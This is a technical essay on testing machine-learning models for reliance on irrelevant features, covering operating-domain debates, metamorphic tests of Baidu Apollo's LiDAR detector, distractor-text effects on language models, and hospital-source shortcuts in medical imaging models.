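| Feature | Can it vary in operation? | Could it have varied with the label? | Cost of a failure | Decision and reason |
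|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall behind the pedestrian | Yes, on every street | Unknown, since nobody recorded the walls | The car may miss someone for its whole approach | Get evidence, because nobody can restrict walls |
| Reflective work clothing | Yes | Probably not, as few photographs show road workers | The car misses people whose job puts them in the road | Get evidence from a small daytime set; AAA's daytime results are reassuring but come from other cars |
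| Sensor noise pattern | Yes, if the supplier changes the sensor or it ages | No, it was the same in every photograph | Every image from the affected cars is at risk | Get evidence from several sensors, because the test set contains only one pattern |
| Compression setting | Only through a software update | Only if pictures with people came from another source | The whole fleet could change overnight | Restrict it in the contract, because the manufacturer controls it, and reopen the question at each update |
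| Road surface | Yes | Yes, people were mostly on paving | The car misses people crossing bare asphalt | Get evidence first here, because training rewarded the reliance |
| Pixel changes calculated by an attacker | Only with access to the camera feed | Yes, faint patterns can predict labels | As high as the attacker can make it | Exclude with a written argument, because someone with that access could simply blank the image |

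The decision in the last row would change if the manufacturer opened the camera feed to outside software. The decision also doesn't cover a pattern printed on a shirt, because the shirt is part of the scene and nobody needs access to the car to put it in front of the camera.

### Whether these failures need evidence of their own

Burton and colleagues treat robustness deficits as a problem that testing can't fully reveal, so other evidence is needed. Machine-learning researchers usually separate robustness from generalization, which is how well a model does on inputs it hasn't seen. Pai instead contends that when a perturbed or abnormal input makes a model fail, the underlying fault is an inadequate definition of the ODD and of how often different inputs occur in it.

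The argument rests on an analogy with conventional airborne software, where engineers treat a lack of robustness as a defect in the requirements. If a program crashes on an altitude reading below sea level, for example, the requirements should have covered such readings. In the same way, Pai wants the ODD to include abnormal and extreme inputs as well as normal ones. The failures they cause then count towards the model's overall error:

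R_p(f) = R_p^(r)(f) + R_p^(g)(f)

Here f is the model and R_p(f) is its generalization error, which for a yes-or-no detector is the same as the field failure rate. R_p^(r)(f) is the part due to a lack of robustness and R_p^(g)(f) is the remainder. In the aircraft example, the detector can miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images for the system to meet its safety target. If it missed 10% for reasons other than a lack of robustness, robustness failures could add at most 2.4 percentage points.

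A single budget prevents a team from reporting a good average and leaving robustness to somebody else. But the formula doesn't help anyone find the errors it divides up. Detector B's known failures on the road, 0.8% of inputs, would all count toward the robustness part. Its test images all had the same noise pattern, though, so both parts would be zero in the test. Pai leaves measuring the robustness part to future work, and suggests basing it on how often abnormal inputs that cause failures occur. Nobody knows that frequency for a feature missing from the list, and for an attack it depends on the attacker.

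Pai's worked example also assumes that the camera works, is calibrated and is firmly mounted, that nothing else at the airport looks like the sign, and that the processing adds nothing unwanted to the images. Pai proposes relaxing the last assumption in later work.

The disagreement makes little practical difference for a feature that somebody has named. Burton and colleagues would want supporting evidence about walls, while Pai would write walls into the ODD and require test data that vary them. Both approaches involve photographing people in front of many walls.

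Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, draw the boundary by where the variation comes from. Their case is a driverless regional train, and in particular a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. They divide "lack of robustness" into three sub-goals:

- The team can argue that robustness against adversarial attacks is not relevant to this train. The evidence is a written argument, approved by people with expertise in safety, AI and the railway.
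- The track detector is robust enough against the adverse conditions in the ODD. On a data set for each condition, its score has to reach a threshold that the team set beforehand.
- A "counterfactual analysis", which looks for conditions nobody has listed, has shown no unknown weaknesses. The score on the examples it produces has to reach a threshold too.

The listed conditions are sensor noise, bad lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects, and geometrical changes to the image. Schnitzer and colleagues give two reasons for leaving attacks out. In the train's risk analysis, the likelihood of an attacker crafting such images was negligible, and researchers still dispute whether testing and hardening a model against them brings any benefit. The risk analysis is the better reason because it bears directly on whether the feature will vary in operation, whereas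 a deficit can still be harmful when the value of testing for it is in doubt.

### Whether anyone would attack with tiny changes

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives a more general reason to leave imperceptible perturbations out of a security argument. It sorts attacks by how much freedom the attacker has. Some attackers can submit anything they like. Others have to keep the content recognisable, like people who crop a pirated boxing match to get it past a copyright filter. The tightest restriction allows only changes that no person could detect. More than fifty papers had proposed defences under rules close to this one, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would be limited to such changes.

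The usual example was a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and is more likely to work. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to handle a missing sign anyway.

An attacker may be able to succeed without changing any input, by waiting for an ordinary one that the model gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences against tiny perturbations make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a published comparison in which a hardened model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

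In a separate passage, co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees with part of this. He argues that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against many models. A simple formula can turn most images into errors for an undefended model, even though such images make up practically none of the space of possible inputs. The right balance between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack depends on the conditions the model will face in use.

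Even where an attack is plausible, evidence about tiny changes may not carry over to larger ones, so larger changes need their own evidence. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for a network that reads handwritten digits. Nobody had yet broken this defence within its limits on how much each pixel could change. When they altered only the background and left the digit legible, the network's robustness fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model.

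For the pedestrian detector, this supports excluding calculated pixel changes as a threat, but they can still help diagnose weaknesses. If tiny changes can fool the detector, it may be relying on the faint predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, and a new camera could disturb those patterns without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues criticize work on small perturbations that claims to improve security, but they accept that there are other reasons to study them.

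### A feature nobody thought of

None of these positions deals well with a feature that nobody has listed. For example, Detector B could be at a manufacturer where nobody has thought of sensor noise.

The strict safety contract also covers the new noise pattern, so B's failures breach it, but no one has gathered evidence that would reveal them. Burton and colleagues state the problem correctly, but do not solve it, when they say that a full argument should support the claim, among others, that results extrapolate to the whole input domain even when the root causes of failure are unknown.

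On Pai's view, B's failures would show that the ODD was inadequate, but only after they had happened. Kaakai and colleagues, who include Pai, call the kind of input that causes such failures a "novelty", meaning that it falls inside the ODD as written but would have fallen outside it if the description had included a missing parameter. In their example of how an omission might come to light, engineers specify a take-off system for speeds up to Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed, and if the engineers meant to include these aircraft, they discover the missing requirement in operation.

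Schnitzer and colleagues add the counterfactual analysis to address unknown features, because they concede that it is difficult to show that a list of conditions is complete. But they don't explain how to build the counterfactual examples, and a score above the threshold covers only the weaknesses that the search happened to reach, so it doesn't establish that there are "no unknown weaknesses."

Random sampling from cars in service doesn't require a list of irrelevant features, and it could have exposed Detector B's failure. But it works only if the fleet already exists and the feature is reasonably common on the road.

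The manufacturer may not be able to avoid the problem by writing a much wider ODD. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify the domain. If they could write down everything that matters in a street scene, they might not need a learned detector.

Each new property also multiplies the number of possible combinations. Ten properties with five possible values each make nearly ten million combinations, and an eleventh raises that to nearly 49 million.

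*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the ODD from recorded data instead of from experts' lists. The method draws a boundary around the conditions in the data, which could catch ranges and combinations that an expert would miss. The resulting description still omits any property that nobody recorded. The only complete description would be the set of all possible grids of pixel values, which rules nothing out and gives no guidance on what to photograph.

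A model also may not have learned to handle everything in its ODD. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the ODD from the part of it that a model covers adequately. For example, a rare traffic sign may be in the ODD, but the model may not cover it adequately if it appears in only a few training images.

### How the list goes wrong

A list copied from the headings of the ODD leaves out features that are not part of the scene, even though it is the quickest to write and looks thorough. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), which covers a drone-spotting system, takes its terms from ISO 34503, a standard for describing the ODDs of automated vehicles. Its scenarios consist of environmental conditions, moving objects such as drones and birds, fixed scenery such as the landscape and the sun, and the attributes of each. For the pedestrian detector, the same headings would produce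 rain, the height of the sun, parked cars and types of pedestrian, but not the compression setting or the car that carried the camera.

Better taxonomies cover more of these features, but not all of them. Kaakai and colleagues include blur, contrast and failed sensors. The six conditions for the driverless train include sensor noise and dirty lenses, but none concerns which route or season the images came from. Schnitzer and colleagues do treat faulty labels and synthetic data as separate concerns, though.

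Test specifications can cause the same oversight. Testing organisations use mannequins that meet set requirements, and Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage developers to design their systems too narrowly. A team that copied its list of clothing from the mannequin's specification would have had no reason to test reflective strips.

A list copied from the ODD is fairly easy to recognise. Dozens of its entries will arise in the scene, and few or none in the processing chain or data collection. Every entry will match a line in the ODD, and the people who built the camera software or drove the collection car will have added nothing.

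Two people can roughly estimate how many features are missing by writing lists independently. If one lists 20 features, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both, the second person found half of the first person's features. If those 15 are also half of all the features that matter, there are 30 in total. The combined lists contain 25, so about five are missing. The estimate assumes that the two people worked independently and that every feature was equally easy to think of. If both copied the same taxonomy, their lists will agree almost perfectly and the estimated number missing will be close to zero, however much the taxonomy leaves out.

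Once the cars are on the road, the team can check its list against their failures. If missed pedestrians cluster by camera serial number, software version or city, and nothing on the list would explain the pattern, the team has found a feature it left out.

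## Changing what should not matter and comparing the outputs

Once a feature is on the list, an engineer can change it and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and they use it for programs whose correct output is impractical to work out. For instance, nobody can check whether a search engine's 50,000 results for "jazz" are complete, but every page it returns for "jazz piano" should also be among them. If any are missing, the engine has a fault, and the tester has found it without knowing the correct results for either search. A rule for how the outputs for two related inputs must compare is called a metamorphic relation.

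### How the test works

To find out whether the example detector depends on walls, an engineer would:

1. Choose the irrelevant feature, here the wall behind a pedestrian.
2. State the relation. For every box in the original photograph, the detector must draw a matching box in the changed one, with edges within ten pixels.
3. Replace the wall in 1,000 photographs and leave the people as they were.
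4. Run the detector on both versions of each photograph.
5. Count the pairs that break the relation.

No step needs a label, so the engineer can use photographs straight from the cars. The method would easily have exposed Detector B's flaw. If the team had copied its 10,000 test images and given the copies the other noise pattern, B would have failed on about 4,000 of the copies.

When a pair breaks the relation, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The woman at the kerb is either in both photographs or in neither, so a detector that draws a box around her in front of only one wall has made a mistake in one of them. This holds only if the relation is a requirement and the edit changed nothing else.

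A pass proves much less than a failure. It covers only the walls that the engineer tried. A detector that misses the woman in both photographs also passes, and one that never draws a box passes every time, so the team still needs an ordinary test on labelled photographs.

### Random points around Baidu's Apollo

By March 2018, Zhou and Sun had used the method on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. They tested the part that finds obstacles with LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses and returns each view of its surroundings as a cloud of points. Apollo's documentation, *3D Obstacle Perception*, describes a filter that removes points outside a "region of interest", the drivable area marked on a detailed map. A neural network then searches the remaining points for obstacles.

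The filter makes for an unusually clear relation. Let O be the set of obstacles that Apollo finds in a scan, and O′ the set it finds after someone adds a few points outside the region. Then

O ⊆ O′

Every obstacle in the original result must also be in the new one, because the filter should throw the extra points away.

Zhou and Sun drew 1,000 scans at random from a recording that Baidu's engineers had made one morning in September 2017. They added 10 points at random places outside the region in each scan, ran the software on the original and altered scans, and compared the results. They then drew new scans and repeated the test with 100 points and with 1,000.

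To keep the programming simple, they compared only the number of obstacles and counted a violation when O had more than O′. This check is weaker than the relation itself. A scan that lost a pedestrian and gained a car that wasn't there would pass, so the real number of violations may be higher than reported.

With 10 added points, 27 of the 1,000 pairs lost at least one obstacle. This rose to 121 pairs with 100 points and 335 with 1,000 points. Even 1,000 points are less than 1% of a typical scan. The lost obstacles included cars, cyclists and pedestrians. In one scan, ten added points made a pedestrian disappear from the results.

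Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Nine days later, Apollo's team confirmed it with the words "It might happen" and suggested fine-tuning the models on altered copies of the training data. The test covered the filter, the network and the step that draws boxes around obstacles, and a violation doesn't reveal which of them failed. Fine-tuning would make sense if the network were at fault, but the filter should have removed the extra points before they reached the network, and retraining the network would be an odd way to fix the filter.

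Zhou and Sun did not report a control run that processed the same scans twice without adding any points. This matters because some detectors give slightly different results for identical inputs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) ran one research model repeatedly on a large set of scans and found that the total number of obstacles it detected varied by four to seven from run to run. They used the median of five runs for that model and for a later version of Apollo's model.

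Random variation can't explain most of the Apollo result, though. It would cause about as many losses with 10 added points as with 1,000, so it can account for roughly 2.7% of pairs at most. The other 30% or so in the largest experiment must come from the added points. Some or all of the result for 10 points could be random variation, which a control of another thousand or so runs would have settled.

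The tests also stopped before the part of Apollo that tracks obstacles from one scan to the next. That part may keep track of an obstacle that disappears from a single scan.

### Whether specks in the air belong to the operating environment

Zhou and Sun justified the extra points as possible particles in the air or sensor noise. They argued that an insect 100 metres away shouldn't hide a pedestrian in front of the car. But insects, dust and sensor noise all occur where cars drive. Mist and smoke produce LiDAR points too, and *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection* presents a collection of real scans of both. This experiment may therefore seem like the wrong example of a failure unrelated to the operating environment.

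The added points still fit the definition of an irrelevant feature, because they don't change which obstacles are on the road. Burton and colleagues wrote about feature dimensions that are not "directly relevant" to the environment, and something can be present in an environment without being relevant in that sense. Pai would presumably say that the ODD should have listed airborne particles, but someone has to test them either way.

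The realism of the points matters more for the percentages. Zhou and Sun scattered their points at random, whereas mist forms clouds and insects are unevenly spread. This doesn't weaken the finding that Apollo had a fault, since the filter should remove any point outside the region, however unnatural. But 2.7% is not a failure rate for the road. In the earlier formula for field failures, this kind of test estimates r₁, the failure rate on inputs with the unfamiliar value. An engineer would have to measure q, the share of road inputs with that value, separately, for instance by counting stray points in scans from cars in service.

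### Shifts within a sensor's normal error

Manufacturers publish how accurate their scanners are, and Pham and colleagues used those figures to decide how large a change to make. They call their method SORBET, and they revised the work in 2025 as *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*. The stated accuracy of three popular scanners ranges from 2 cm to 10 cm. SORBET moves a point p to a new position

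p̃ = p + δ, where ‖δ‖ ≤ 2 cm

so the total shift in three dimensions is never more than 2 cm. The scans came from KITTI, a public collection of street recordings. They already contain the real scanner's error, which KITTI's makers put at 2 cm, so SORBET adds a second error to the first. Even if both pointed the same way, the total would be 4 cm, within the 5 cm that the scanner's specification allows.

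SORBET also imitates repainting a white car black by deleting 60% of the points on each obstacle, because dark surfaces return less laser light. Pham and colleagues ran five detectors on 3,769 scans, with 15 variants of their changes. The table shows how much the number of detected obstacles changed. For the 2 cm shifts, the table gives the largest result from three ways of drawing the random shifts.

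| Detector | Obstacles found in the original scans | Change after shifts of up to 2 cm across the whole scan | Change after deleting 60% of each obstacle's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 13,047 | 17.5% | 23.5% |
| PointPillar | 13,296 | 9.6% | 20.8% |
| Apollo | 9,777 | 6.8% | 20.1% |
| VoxelRCNN | 11,908 | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| TED | 13,064 | 3.1% | 9.8% |

TED and VoxelRCNN detect only cars, which are large targets, so their better scores may not carry over to pedestrians. The results also depended on how the random shifts were distributed. Uniform shifts changed none of TED's detections, but shifts drawn from a bell curve with the same 2 cm limit changed about 400, so a test with only uniform shifts would have given TED a perfect score. For PointPillar, the uniform shifts did more damage.

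The deletion test is less clearly about an irrelevant feature. A car's colour shouldn't affect whether the detector finds it, but deleting points removes information the detector may need. A distant pedestrian may reflect only a handful of points, and perhaps no detector could find the pedestrian from 40% of them. In that case, retraining wouldn't help, and the engineer should shorten the distance in the safety contract.

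A 2 cm shift moved most detected obstacles by less than 10 cm. For deviations in position or size of more than 10 cm, Pham and colleagues also report medians of five to eight times the shift. The 2024 paper explains that the medians exclude smaller deviations, so they could not have been below five.

They fed the position errors from Apollo's detector into two programs that predict where nearby vehicles will go. On average, the predictions moved sideways by less than 0.16 metres in Trajectron++, a research model, and by less than 0.3 metres in Apollo's own predictor. But when Trajectron++ received the detector's largest error, 5.9 metres, in one frame out of three, it predicted that a car in its lane would end up on the pavement. In simulation, large errors sometimes made Apollo stop briefly for no reason, but its planned path stayed the same.

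Pham and colleagues retrained three of the detectors on data in which two thirds of the scans contained the changes, but this helped only a little. For small shifts across the whole scan, the number of changed detections fell by between 0.8% and 10.6%. These must be relative reductions, because the detector that improved most had only 6.4% of its detections change before retraining.

Retraining helped more with deleted points. The retrained detectors found 6.5% to 10.8% more obstacles in the thinned scans, but 4.4% to 5.1% fewer in the original ones. A team that retrains against one irrelevant feature therefore also has to repeat its ordinary test.

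### Editing photographs

Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three neural networks that turn camera images into steering angles. They changed the brightness and contrast of the images, blurred, shifted and rotated them, and added artificial rain and fog. The steering angle should stay about the same after such changes, but "about" needs a number, since a car can safely follow slightly different angles. With a strict tolerance, the tester wastes time on harmless differences. With a loose one, real faults get through. Tian and colleagues accepted the result for a changed image if

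(human's angle − network's angle)² ≤ λ × MSE

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ is a number that the tester chooses. With λ = 5, the three networks together broke the rule 4,448 times in artificial rain and 741 times in fog. This version does need a label, the angle that a human gave for the original image, but nobody has to label the changed copies.

Some changes to an image alter the right answer. If an engineer rotates an image by 30 degrees, the correct steering angle may be quite different. Tian and colleagues therefore ignored any simple change that moved a network's average error by more than a set amount. But this filter can also hide serious faults. If darker images made a network steer badly in every scene, its average error would rise, and the filter would discard darkening along with the large rotations. Before seeing how the model performs,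 a person needs to decide which changes alter the right answer.

An edit can also change more than the tester intended. Researchers at a Fraunhofer centre in Maryland tested drone software in simulation by rotating the drone's surroundings, which should not have affected how it flew. The drone had trouble landing in some orientations because the researchers had not rotated the sun, so a shadow sometimes fell on the landing pad. The test did reveal a weakness in the drone's vision system, but it involved shadows rather than rotation.

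Swapping backgrounds carries the same risk, since the pasting itself may have caused some of the misses that Zlotnikov and colleagues counted. An engineer could check this for the example detector by cutting each person out and pasting them in front of another photograph of the same wall. If the detector loses 4 people in 1,000 after this control edit and 60 after a change of wall, the new walls account for about 56 of the losses. If it lost 58 after the control edit, the pasting would account for nearly all 60.

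The edited photograph also has to meet the assumptions in the safety contract. If the editing program pastes a pedestrian two metres above the pavement, the engineer learns nothing about city streets from the image.

### Adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem

For language models, the edit can be as simple as an extra sentence. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) repeats an example from 2023. In it, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. A language model got this right, but failed when the problem also said that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. The extra sentence doesn't change the answer, but it implies that the father was 14 when Claire was born, so an edit that preserves the answer can still make a problem implausible.

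GSM-NoOp, a 2024 test, added irrelevant clauses to school maths problems. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 65%. The GSM-NoOp data was not released, so Qu and Gomes rebuilt it. They also made a control version with neutral clauses of the same length that contain the same numbers. If a model fails with the distracting clause but succeeds with the neutral one, the extra length can't be the reason. CatAttack, a 2025 method, used stock remarks that fit any problem, such as a fact about how much cats sleep.

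Newer models still have this weakness. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that looked relevant. The passages, typically 37 words long, reduced the share of correct answers from 58.7% to 46.4%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with them. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, hardly changed, but its overall accuracy was only average, and a stable score can mean that a model makes the same mistakes with and without the passage.

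When asked to explain themselves, the models gave final answers that followed from their written reasoning about as often with the passage (84.6%) as without it (85.9%). Someone reading a single response would therefore probably not notice the failure, but comparing responses to the two versions exposes it. Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data, so most readers can't check that the passages really leave the correct answers unchanged.

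Text that doesn't look relevant does much less harm on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put thousands of meaningless made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests. For each question i, they measured

Δᵢ = share of correct answers with the extra text − share without it

The average of Δᵢ is the change in accuracy, in which gains and losses offset each other. The average of |Δᵢ| measures how much the results changed in either direction. The table gives both for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, along with the average loss on the tenth of questions with the largest losses. Zhang and colleagues corrected the last two columns for random variation.

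| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in accuracy (points) | Average change per question, either way (points) | Average loss on the worst-hit tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

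GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but it lost about 20 points on a tenth of the questions and made up for this on others. A team that compared only the two accuracy scores would have concluded that the extra text was harmless. The affected questions also differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. One model's failures therefore don't predict another's, and the team has to run the test again for each model.

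Whether the weakness has shrunk depends on the model and the text. In Zhang's tests, GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that answered without a separate reasoning stage, but GPT-5.4 did worse on MMLU-Pro than the older GPT-4.1. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements about cause and effect barely changed across eight versions of a task, while those of a smaller Gemini model depended on the prompt. Akimitsu's average loss of 12.3 points isn't comparable with GSM-NoOp's 65%, because the first is an average over hard problems and the second is the worst result on easy ones. Akimitsu's most affected model lost 27.3 points.

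The evidence on reasoning is mixed too. Zhang and colleagues found that even a little reasoning greatly reduced the effect of meaningless text on GPT-5.4, though the effect on some questions was still large. In Akimitsu's tests, models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only five models had no reasoning mode, so reasoning may still give some protection. Gibberish may be easier for a model to ignore than a passage that looks like part of the problem.

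### How large a change, how many runs and how many pairs

The safety contract and the sensor's specification are better guides to how large a change to test than the tester's sense of what looks small. It also helps to try several sizes, as Zhou and Sun did, because random variation can't explain a steady rise in violations as the changes get larger. All of these tests sample changes at random or from a fixed list. Searching for the most damaging change of a given size is a different kind of test, and it usually finds more failures.

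Some systems can give different outputs for the same input, contrary to Pai's observation that a trained model always gives the same one. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and other programs may make random choices when preparing the input. An engineer should therefore run the unchanged inputs at least twice and count how many pairs of outputs still break the relation. Zhang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each question without the extra text and 20 with it. They needed that many because the worst-hit tenth of any set of questions will look bad partly by luck.

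The number of pairs needed depends on what the engineer wants to know. If a change causes a violation in 2.7% of pairs, 110 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That is enough for a system that always gives the same output for the same input, because a single violation proves a fault. If the system also breaks the relation in 1% of pairs by chance, the engineer needs about 1,000 changed pairs and 1,000 control pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing the two rates. If no pair breaks the relation, the earlier bound of 3/n applies to the violation rate for that change on similar inputs, where n is the number of pairs.

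These numbers apply only to independent pairs, and edited copies of the same input are not independent. Akimitsu collected 45,402 responses to just 60 problems. Treating the responses as independent would give a standard error of about 0.5 points for the effect of the irrelevant passage, but Akimitsu accounted for the repeated problems and models and got 2.7 points. An engineer who edits 100 street photographs in 100 different ways also has to account for the repeated photographs.

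## Checking for traces of where the data came from and how it was processed

Engineers can change the background of a pedestrian image by pasting the person onto another one. A camera's trace is harder to change because it may cover the whole image, and engineers may not know what it looks like. They can still look for such source artefacts if they know where each image came from and which software processed it.

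### How the source gives away the answer

Suppose a team is training a model to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays. North Hospital, which treats very ill patients, supplies 1,000 X-rays, and 900 of them show pneumonia. South Hospital, which mostly screens healthy people, supplies another 1,000, and 100 of them show pneumonia. The hospitals have different scanners, so a network can use an image's appearance to identify which hospital it came from.

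Suppose also that the lungs are hard to read, and a model that uses only the lungs is right for 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones. A model that ignores the lungs and labels every North image "pneumonia" and every South image "healthy" is right 90% of the time.

Combining the two clues doesn't improve accuracy, so the most accurate model for this data ignores the lungs. The lungs look healthy in 180 of North's 900 sick patients and in 80 of its 100 healthy ones, so "pneumonia" is still the better guess for a North patient whose lungs look healthy.

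The team now holds out a random fifth of the images from each hospital as a test set. The test images come from the same scanners, with the same shares of sick patients:

| Test images | Model that reads the lungs | Model that recognises the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 400 held out from North and South | 320 right (80%) | 360 right (90%) |
| 1,000 from a new hospital, half with pneumonia | 800 right (80%) | 500 right (50%) |

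The second model gives every patient at the new hospital the same answer, based on which scanner the hospital's images resemble. Yet the team would have chosen this model if they had relied on the random test set. The scanner has the same role here as the paving did in the pedestrian detector example.

Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital exposes the problem. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The second model, which recognises the hospital, has an AUC of 0.90 on the combined test set but 0.5 within either hospital. Per-hospital accuracy would not expose the problem, because this model is still right for 90% of North's patients.

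### The early chest X-ray studies

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found much the same thing in real hospitals. They trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was labelled in 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on patients from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

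Ranking the combined patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on these patients, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so part of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. Although this made the network look much better on the internal test than it was, training on both hospitals didn't clearly make it worse elsewhere. In Indiana it scored 0.815, while networks trained on just one of the two hospitals scored 0.725 and 0.756.

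To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients always had pneumonia overall. Only the split between the hospitals changed:

| Patients with pneumonia in the training data | AUC on new patients from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 5%, NIH 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
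| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the internal test. None of this improvement carried over to Indiana, though the differences in the last column are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

A source can also be a single department within a hospital. Another network correctly classified all 6,254 test X-rays from Mount Sinai as inpatient or emergency. Zech and colleagues noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different makers and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1%, against 32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could have used the scanner as a clue to whether a patient had pneumonia.

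Two years later, many teams were training networks to detect COVID-19 on data in which every positive X-ray came from one source and every negative one from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a data set, with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images showed a similar drop when tested on the first data set, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

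The networks relied partly on the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative one rose about a millionfold. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, and only about 4 in 1,000 had a larger effect. Simpler networks lost as much performance on the other data set, as did networks tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

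In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases. The hospitals in Zech's study did so, but the network still used the difference in their rates of positive cases. So the rates also need to be similar, or the team has to correct for the difference.

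### Whether newer medical models still do this

Networks trained in the standard way still fail like this. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) trained one to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.999 on held-out images from the same collection and 0.629 on each of two others. Those two should have been easier, because everyone in them without tuberculosis was healthy, whereas half the comparison patients in the original collection had another illness. They also removed every image that might have a duplicate in another collection and retrained the network, which then had AUCs of 0.733 and 0.678 on the other two collections. They didn't trace the remaining loss to a particular artefact, so differences in patients or labels may explain some of it.

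MedSigLIP, a general medical model used without any training on these labels, scored 0.907 and 0.976 on the same two collections. It could not have learned from those labels which traces accompanied tuberculosis in the original collection. However, its own training data may have included some of the images, and it scored only 0.800 on the original collection, which had harder comparison patients.

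Most current models for tissue samples start from a foundation model, a large network that turns any image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small classifier then makes the diagnosis from the embedding. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 image patches from five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated

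robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre

where both counts are totals over all patches. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. For another, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier could name the medical centre from the embedding 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83% of the time.

To see whether the centre caused wrong diagnoses, they used a different classifier, which gives each patch the most common diagnosis among its nearest neighbours, so they could identify the neighbours behind each error. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misdiagnosed patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did. This is much stronger evidence than the 99.3%, because it connects the centre to wrong diagnoses.

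In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 20 models with a revised index that runs from 0 to 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, reports scores between 0.463 and 0.877. Correcting both the image colours and the embeddings did not remove the loss of performance between centres. In one resulting error, described in analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples.

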